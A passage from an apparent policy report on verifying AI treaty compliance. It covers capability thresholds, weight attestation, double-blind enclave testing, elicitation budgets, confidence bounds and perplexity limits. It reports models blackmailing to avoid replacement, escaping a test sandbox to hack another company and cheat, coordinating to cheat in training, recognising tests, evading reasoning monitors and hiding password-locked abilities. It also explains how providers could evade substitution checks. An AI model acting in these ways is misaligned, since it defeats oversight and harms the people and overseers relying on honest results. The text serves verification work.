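- A quick procedure for challenges, with consequences that increase in steps, so that a violation comes to light before the developer has finished the model and copied it.

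Past agreements suggest that inspectors can answer a question without learning other secrets if the question is narrow enough. At Votkinsk, American inspectors had to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked alike in their canisters. The two sides agreed on an X-ray machine that imaged part of the canister, so the Americans could check the type without learning everything about the missile. The arrangement took years to negotiate, but it allowed resident inspections at a working missile factory.

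Daley's example concerns computing power. Checks on capability and connections would be harder to filter, because the fact being verified is often itself the secret. If an inspector establishes that a model can find unknown flaws in industrial software, the inspector's government has learned something of military value about a rival. A list of the systems that can open breakers on the national grid is also a list of targets. The agency could reduce the exposure by reporting only whether each model is above or below a set threshold and whether each control room complies. Its staff would still know the details, and their home countries' intelligence services would want them. A state's right to reject individual inspectors is partly a response to this problem, though it can look like a loophole.

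## Testing what a model can do and how it behaves

Once inspectors have access to a model, they need a test whose result both governments will accept. The country that owns the model might present a weakened copy, and the testing country might use its questions to spy or might exaggerate its findings. No government has yet tested a rival's model under a treaty, so the six steps below combine proposals with pilots among organisations that were already cooperating.

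The steps apply mainly to capability tests, which require coaching the model. Coaching would spoil a behaviour test, which has to record what the model does when nobody steers it.

### 1. State the claim as a threshold

The grid rule covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software without expert help. Honest testers could disagree about which software counts, how long the model may take, and how often it must succeed. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found similar vagueness in AI companies' safety policies, which used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists what a test should measure, including the harmful outcome, who is trying to cause it, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes.

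A workable threshold for the grid might be a 1% success rate when programmers with no security training spend five days using the model to try to exploit an undisclosed flaw in one of ten listed industrial controllers. The testers could plant the flaws themselves so that the model could not have read about them.

Negotiators would have to choose between testing people who use the model and testing the model alone. A model tested alone can make hundreds of attempts overnight without supervision, but the test may miss what a determined person adds. Trials with people come closer to the real danger, but they are slow and need a comparison group without the model. Results also depend on what participants have to produce. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had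 only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. But a trial of models from mid-2025, in which 153 people did the laboratory work itself, found no significant effect on whether they completed it. The same model could therefore exceed a threshold based on written plans but stay below one based on completed laboratory work.

Karnofsky suggests designing each threshold around a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test would be too expensive to repeat often, so testers would start with cheaper tests of skills the task requires. A model that fails those probably does not need the limit eval, but one that passes may still not be dangerous. The threshold is incomplete until the two sides can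 say, before testing, which result would mean a model has crossed it.

### 2. Show that the tested model is the one in use

Comparing hashes of the weights is the simplest and cheapest check, but the developer could keep the declared file on a disk while using another model to serve customers.

Inspectors can also put the same questions to the tested model and the public service and compare the answers. Models have stable quirks, such as picking certain numbers more often when asked for a random one, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows how to use the pattern of many one-word answers as a fingerprint. It cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Some of those providers may have compressed the model to save money, but the audit suggests that mismatches are common even when there is no treaty to evade.

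A provider trying to deceive inspectors can defeat this check. It can send only some requests to the substitute, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically, or recognise test questions and pass those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. The best method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which can reveal even a minor change of version. To use it, inspectors need a reference copy of the model and a provider willing to disclose the probabilities.

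The strongest option is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a hash of the weights and software it has loaded. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed comparing the signed hashes from training, testing and deployment, and estimated that the method would be ready in one to four years. It would work only where the model runs on suitable chips, so the grid operator's servers would need them too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checks, so that the parties would not need to trust each other's chips.

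*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links a model's hash to its test score. The system signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes it in a log. A user can later check that an answer came from the tested model. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the secure memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on an ordinary AI chip with somewhat different settings. An inspector could therefore have an authentic score for a weaker model than the one in use.

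An agency would do best to require hashes and attestation, and to compare outputs at unannounced times as a further check. Warning signs would include a mismatched hash and, less obviously, a model that regularly performed better for customers than it had for inspectors.

### 3. Keep the weights and the questions secret

A developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them, or to fail exactly those that would reveal a banned ability. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test material had got into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. If the developer instead gave the tester the weights, the tester would have a copy of the model. Outside testers today usually send their questions through the developer's own service and rely on a contract to keep them private, which would not satisfy a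 rival government.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. Google kept the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite secret from the testers, and the testers kept their questions secret from Google. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which had never shown them to any model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran that test and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own questions. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the procedure has seven steps:

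1. The developer prepares the model and the tester prepares the questions.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave, a part of the chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compare this with the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
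5. Each uploads its real material.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either side may black out parts of its code, but those parts can use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed should receive it.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can run but not how well the model performed. The pilot also depended on trust that rivals would not have. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud company do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini. Partners can accept such terms, but China would be unlikely to accept them from Google, or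 the United States from Alibaba.

The pilot was also limited in size, since it ran on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design the chip's protections to withstand advanced physical attacks. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

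The most ambitious proposal is a jointly verified data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would put it in a neutral country or under an international institution. Engineers from both sides would check the hardware, and nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. The building might have no outside network connection, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device if someone attacked it. The developer would bring in its model and the tester its questions, and only the test result would leave.

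Human assessors could take over where automated tests were inconclusive, but they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues would therefore let an assessor send out only a yes or no for each judgment, and perhaps bar assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. They think construction of the centre could start immediately, though they acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. No such centre exists, but in July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began offering something a little like it, a sealed environment where developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data (NIST, 2026). NIST calls itself a neutral third party, which is a fair description between two American companies but not between the United States and China.

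An enclave is cheaper for a fixed list of questions. The shared data centre suits tests in which inspectors need to retrain the model or change their approach as they learn. In either place, testers could use the questions to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a tester who asks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's army. They suggest that reviewers from neutral states could examine the secret questions first.

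The test also has to contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to CSIS, they reached the internet, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. A model that might be above the grid threshold could do the same, so it should be tested in a building with no external connection. Signs of failure would include unexpected outgoing traffic and much better results on old secret questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

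### 4. Fix the elicitation effort in advance

The two sides should agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time for a test before anyone sees a result, because afterwards each would argue for the level of effort that favoured its case.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, shows how much the effort can matter. The institute gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five public test sets, covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it was not. Each attempt allowed up to 999 answers and had a limit of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, the fragments of words that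 models read and write. On one set of expert questions, the institute allowed 5 million tokens, about 78 times the usual limit of 64,000.

The institute also used results from hacking tests in which ten models had attempted 71 separate challenges with up to 50 million tokens each, and five had attempted a simulated 32-step network attack with up to 100 million. In hacking, mathematics and several other areas, models kept solving more tasks as their token budgets rose well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally did better with the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget could increasingly understate what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance at each level of computing instead of a single score.

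An outside inspector could repeat much of this. The five main test sets are public, the budgets are stated, and a program checks the answers for three of the sets. An AI model marks the other two, so the inspector would need the same model to get comparable scores. The hacking results would be harder to reproduce, because the inspector would need the institute's simulated network and, for one model, a version that Anthropic supplied for testing.

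The simplest choice for a treaty test is a fixed budget, which makes models easy to compare but soon becomes too small. Testers could instead continue until more computing stops helping, which reveals more but makes the cost unpredictable. A third option is to match the effort to the resources a likely attacker would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's policy 75% on this point because it links testing effort to attackers' resources, and marks it down partly because it doesn't state what resources it assumes. Matching the attacker seems best for the grid rule, provided that the treaty specifies the attacker's resources. If the model's performance is still rising steeply when the budget runs out, the test has shown only part of its ability.

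Even a generous budget may not reveal an ability that the developer has hidden. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to show a dangerous skill only after it receives a secret password. Ordinary elicitation might miss the skill, so they treat every test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it might take one to five years to develop a way to prove that elicitation was sufficient, and thought this might be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

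### 5. Report the result with its uncertainty

If a model's true success rate on the grid task is *p*, the chance that it fails 300 independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so if the model fails all 300, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of attempts for this claim. A model with a success rate just under 1% could still succeed nearly 10,000 times in a million attempts.

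For larger tests, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of attempts.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | About 72,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has about a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but an attacker who could run it a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Trials with people are slow to run in large numbers, since 300 attempts of five days each would take 1,500 working days.

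The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always did the same thing on a given task, they would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 9.5% instead of 1%. Developers' published figures often leave this unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries. In Google's report on Gemini, the number of tries per task varied from 5 to 30. The formula cannot use these counts directly, or a zero reported without any count.

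Results above zero need the same care. In the sample declaration, model A solved 3 of 40 tasks, or 7.5%. If the tasks are a fair sample of the problems the rule covers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%, so the agency could not tell from the declared figure whether the model's true success rate was below a 10% threshold.

More attempts can strengthen a clean result, one in which testers find no dangerous ability, but Kaur shows that a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can need far fewer attempts. Suppose an expert team draws out a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and mistakenly reports it in 10% of those that lack it. If this team finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of questions that flags a dangerous model once in 1,000 tries and a safe one once in 2,000, testers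 would need about 4,400 clean answers for the same evidence. A team that reported the ability 90% of the time with both kinds of model would provide no evidence.

These limits hold only for the elicitation used. If the model fails 300 times with poor tools, that puts its success rate with those tools below 1%, but the rate might be 20% with better tools. The report should therefore state, with the result, the number of attempts, how the testers chose the tasks, and the tools and computing they allowed.

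### 6. Say which changes require a retest

Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often alter a model between an outside test and its release. Retesting after every alteration would be safest, but a service that changes weekly would never be released. A fixed timetable is easier to manage but could leave a dangerous change unexamined for months. CSIS sensibly recommends reassessment after material changes in performance, but detecting those changes also requires testing.

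A treaty could instead list changes that inspectors can see without a test: new weights, new tools, a higher limit on computing, or access for a new group of users. Any of these would trigger a short version of the original test, and a markedly different score would trigger the full test. For changes to the weights, Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of how much the current model differs from the tested one. This could spare a developer a full retest after a small correction, though a small change in the weights can sometimes have a large effect.

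The list should include the discovery of a better elicitation method, even though it doesn't change the model itself. A model that was below the threshold in March may be above it in June because someone has published better tools. A developer that declares no changes for a year while its customers report steadily better results would also warrant a visit.

### Sampling behaviour

To find out whether a model would forge an engineer's approval, an inspector needs a sample of situations in which forgery would be useful but nobody has asked for it. Asking the model to forge an approval would only show that it can. Testers have three main ways to get such a sample.

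The first is a simulated workplace. Testers give the model a job, a mailbox and some tools, add a difficulty, and watch what it does. In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in 96% of runs it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not predict how often it would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. For the grid, testers could simulate a control room in which the engineer is slow to answer and a line is overheating. These tests are safe and repeatable, but a model may recognise that it is being tested.

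Honesty tests, the second method, have to separate lies from mistakes. Testers first ask a neutral question, such as whether a relay is faulty, to find out what the model treats as true. They then ask again in a setting that rewards a different answer, for example where a manager wants a clean safety report. If the model contradicts its earlier answer without new evidence, they count the second answer as dishonest. They can also compare a model's account of its work with the log of what it did.

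The third method examines records of real use, which avoids the problem of artificial test conditions. Suppose a model proposes 50,000 grid commands a month and inspectors check 3,000 at random without finding a forged approval. The forgery rate is then probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 50 forgeries a month. Inspectors can do better by searching all the records for commands without a matching signature. But the operator keeps the records, and they contain private information about staff and customers.

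Records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. According to CSIS, one timeline of the Hugging Face incident begins weeks before the break-in, when models in training received unintentionally impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated the channel they used to coordinate. An inspector reading the training logs would have had a good warning, although the hacking test was meant only to measure ability.

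The system around a model also affects how it behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes an experiment that keeps one model fixed and changes the system around it. In one version the model answers directly, and in another it must present a plan and wait for the user to confirm or edit it. Grid inspectors could likewise test the model with the control room's own instructions, tools and approval screen. Results from the developer's laboratory might not hold in a control room where the screen lets an engineer approve fifty commands with one click.

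According to the sample declaration, model A forged no approvals in 2,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the forgery rate is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. At 1,000 proposals a day, the model could still forge one or two approvals daily. If the 2,000 trials were 200 repeats of ten situations, the evidence is much weaker, because the model might behave quite differently in an eleventh.

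### How the IAEA's laboratories handle a sample

The IAEA has a well-tested way to produce results that several governments will believe. An inspector wipes a surface with clean cotton cloths, usually several for each place, and seals them in bags. Staff at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, give each sample a code so that the analysts do not know which country it came from. They keep some of the material in an archive and send other parts to a network of more than twenty approved laboratories in member states, along with control samples whose contents the IAEA already knows. If one laboratory makes a mistake, the other laboratories' results or the control sample results will probably reveal it.

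An AI agency could copy much of this. It could have testing teams in several countries run the same procedure on the same model. It could also give them control models, some with an ability that the agency had hidden. A team that found the hidden ability in 18 of the 20 models that had it would have an estimated detection rate of 90%, the kind of figure required for Kaur's calculation. Hiding the tested model's origin would be harder, because a model's quirks tend to identify it.

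Laboratories that analyse the same uranium particle should agree within a known error, because its isotopes do not depend on who measures them. But two honest AI testing teams may get very different scores if one has found a better way to use the model. The agency should probably treat such a disagreement as a finding about how well each team elicited the model's abilities, and give more weight to a reproducible success than to a failure.

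Models are better evidence than dust in one respect, because testers can run an exact copy of a model as often as they like, whereas analysis can use up a particle. If the agency kept a sealed copy in the neutral data centre, it could test the model again years later with new methods, much as a laboratory can re-examine an archived wipe with better instruments. Leaving the weights there permanently would probably be the hardest request in this procedure for a developer to accept.

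## Why capability verification lags behind the models

If two nuclear inspectors from hostile countries weigh the same can of plutonium, they will get nearly the same figure. Rost argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) that the IAEA's ability to hold states to account rests on measurements of this kind. The paper compares the IAEA with five arrangements for governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary promises. Accountability here means that an overseer can observe what someone does, make them justify it and impose consequences. Only the IAEA and the US regulator of medical devices get the top mark. The IAEA gets it because its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. Rost finds nothing equivalent for the abilities of an AI model.

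The ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost presents the patterns among them as hypotheses. Nuclear measurement is also less exact than the contrast suggests, since an operator at a large plant could take several bombs' worth of plutonium without reliably setting off an alarm. But the IAEA knows roughly how large its errors are, while people who test AI models usually don't know how large theirs are. The reasons they don't know differ enough that no single remedy would address them all.

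### Showing that an ability is absent

If a model takes control of a test circuit breaker, inspectors can watch the breaker open and repeat the attack. Failures prove much less, because even 300 in a row only put an upper bound on the model's success rate with the tools the testers used.

Testers can miss much of what a model can do. In the 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to each problem. The model had not changed, and customers were already using it. An inspector who had tested it before this discovery would have concluded that it could hardly do such problems.

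The IAEA also has to look for undeclared nuclear work that may not exist. Its search is narrower than a search for hidden AI capabilities, because physics limits the ways to make bomb material and inspectors can recognise the equipment required. Nobody has a list of all the ways to get a model to show what it can do.

Rost adds that AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, must be as capable as what they inspect. This seems only partly right. A program can check whether an attack opens the breaker even if no inspector could have written the attack. The inspector's skill matters when the model fails, because only someone who knows how to do the task would notice that the model came close or would have succeeded with a better tool.

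### Scores that depend on the set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar computer games. The software around the model, called the set-up, controls things like what the model sees and how it enters its moves. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

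If a treaty restricted every model that scored above 80%, Astra would be restricted under the adapted set-up but not under the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. That is well above Astra's score on the same set-up and well below its score on the adapted one, so even Astra's rank is uncertain.

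Capability means what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort, so 100% is the right figure for Astra. But that makes Fable's 79% harder to interpret, because it does not show how much an adapted set-up would add. A treaty would need the standard set-up to compare models on equal terms and the adapted ones to find out what each model can do.

### Tests that wear out

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its games, but the best AI models scored under 1%. Astra reached 100% eight months later. An agency that tested models once a year might have recorded a score near zero one spring and a perfect score the next, with no warning in between.

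Older tests stayed useful for longer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting the results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93% without cheating. Once several models score near that limit, the exam can no longer distinguish them.

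New tests are also becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Treaty negotiations move much more slowly than model capabilities. Negotiators spent six years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the talks failed. Over a negotiation that long, a treaty text that named ARC-AGI-3 as its yardstick would have been out of date within the first year.

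A test wearing out matters less when the rule sets a fixed threshold. If a rule bars models from succeeding in more than 1% of attempts on the grid task, the test still works after every new model has exceeded that limit. But the agency loses early warning, because a test that models either fail completely or pass completely cannot show that a model is getting close to the limit. The test questions may also leak, since they become harder to keep secret the more often the agency uses them.

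### Gains after the test

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems and behaving as the developer wants. The second stage can add a great deal to the base model that pretraining produces. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly identical pretraining results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. An inspector who had tested only the earliest would have underestimated what Anthropic could do with a base model of that quality. New tools or more computing time can raise a model's performance further without changing its weights.

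Inspectors who wait for a public release start even further behind. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in December, lists three unreleased models. In August Anthropic already had one that predicted text about as well as Fable 5.2, which it released later. In November its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The agency would therefore need access to unreleased models and the right to test them soon after training.

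### Models that recognise tests

A model may act differently when it recognises a test, whereas the mass of plutonium does not depend on whether inspectors are weighing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

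Suppose a model forges an approval in 1% of ordinary situations, recognises 80% of tests, and never forges one when it recognises a test. In 2,000 trials, inspectors would see about four forgeries instead of twenty and estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 20,000 trials would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate just as wrong.

Ability tests have the same problem if a model fails on purpose. This may be the most serious cause of the lag, because the usual ways to improve a test, such as adding questions and allowing more attempts, don't help.

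### No unit for ability

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is a useful unit because anyone with the right instruments can measure it and it corresponds to a definite danger, roughly one bomb. No measure of AI ability has both properties. Training compute, the present proxy, is measurable but tracks ability less and less closely. For example, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, below California's threshold.

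The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. In its standard form, the method gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and fits them to the results with a formula:

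expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

The number *a* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model ten points above the test's difficulty would score about 73%, and one thirty points above it about 95%. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index, unlike a single exam, can continue after a test stops being useful.

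The index inherits the weaknesses of the scores that go into it, including their dependence on the set-up. It also has a sizeable margin of error, with Epoch AI giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which contains hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results or compare them directly with Epoch's. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and 174 on the public one, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026.

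METR's "time horizon" is easier to picture. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But even basic conclusions about the pace of AI depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

A larger difficulty is that no score on either scale corresponds to a particular danger, as a quantity of plutonium corresponds to a bomb. A model could gain ten index points by improving at mathematics and be no better at attacking a power grid. A general index would therefore be a poor way to enforce the grid rule, because it doesn't measure that ability separately.

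### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's leaders prefer perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts each of the last three words of "The engineer opened the breaker" from the words before it, and gives "opened" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "breaker" 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, the same as 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, so the typical probability is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this figure, or 4. The model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

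Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 in the example. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes an equivalent calculation, which averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A lower loss is better, and perfect prediction would give zero.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses, a measure of error in predicting text, for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction could be used to compare models from different developers. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which means it typically gives the right token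 a probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

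There may be little time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, 0.70 would have taken nearly a year and a half. The loss curve may be unreliable, because OpenAI measured the losses on a small body of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely.

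Perplexity would suit an agency because inspectors with access to the base model could compute it quickly from a secret text, without working out how best to prompt the model or arguing about which tools to give it. It is probably the closest AI equivalent to weighing a can of nuclear material.

Perplexity scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If another developer's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a limit that ignored this difference would make its models look closer to the limit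 than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard. Inspectors could, for instance, calculate the loss per character on the same text for every developer.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

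The most important reason is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this point by comparing OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Typical probability of the right token | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
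| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is powerful, but a high loss does not show that it is weak, so an agency would still face the problem of proving absence. It could use perplexity to choose which models to examine first, but not to decide which ones it could safely ignore.

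Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they end pretraining or by training the model partly on a different objective. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, because it would give the right token zero probability. They think auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice crude tricks, but that some changes would be hard to classify as cheating.

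Kaplan's argument that an index is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, is less convincing. A developer could run the official tests with a mediocre set-up and sell the model with a good one, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how large the difference could be. Inspectors would have to do their own elicitation in either case.

The remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller base models, which Kaplan fears would be less safe. Errors in the reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. As evidence, Kaplan gives scores for bad behaviour in automated tests of four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

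Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, according to 凤凰网, which may partly explain its good result. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. The evidence covers only four models from one company, too few to show which danger is greater.

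Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Because perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, they would add other limits. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models. Developers would also check how easily a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to progress in monitoring.

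Those measures depend heavily on a developer's private information. METR had unusually good access when it tried to assess the speed-up at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A friendly evaluator with inside access could not turn it into an agreed number, so two rival governments would probably find that even harder.

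### What could narrow the gap

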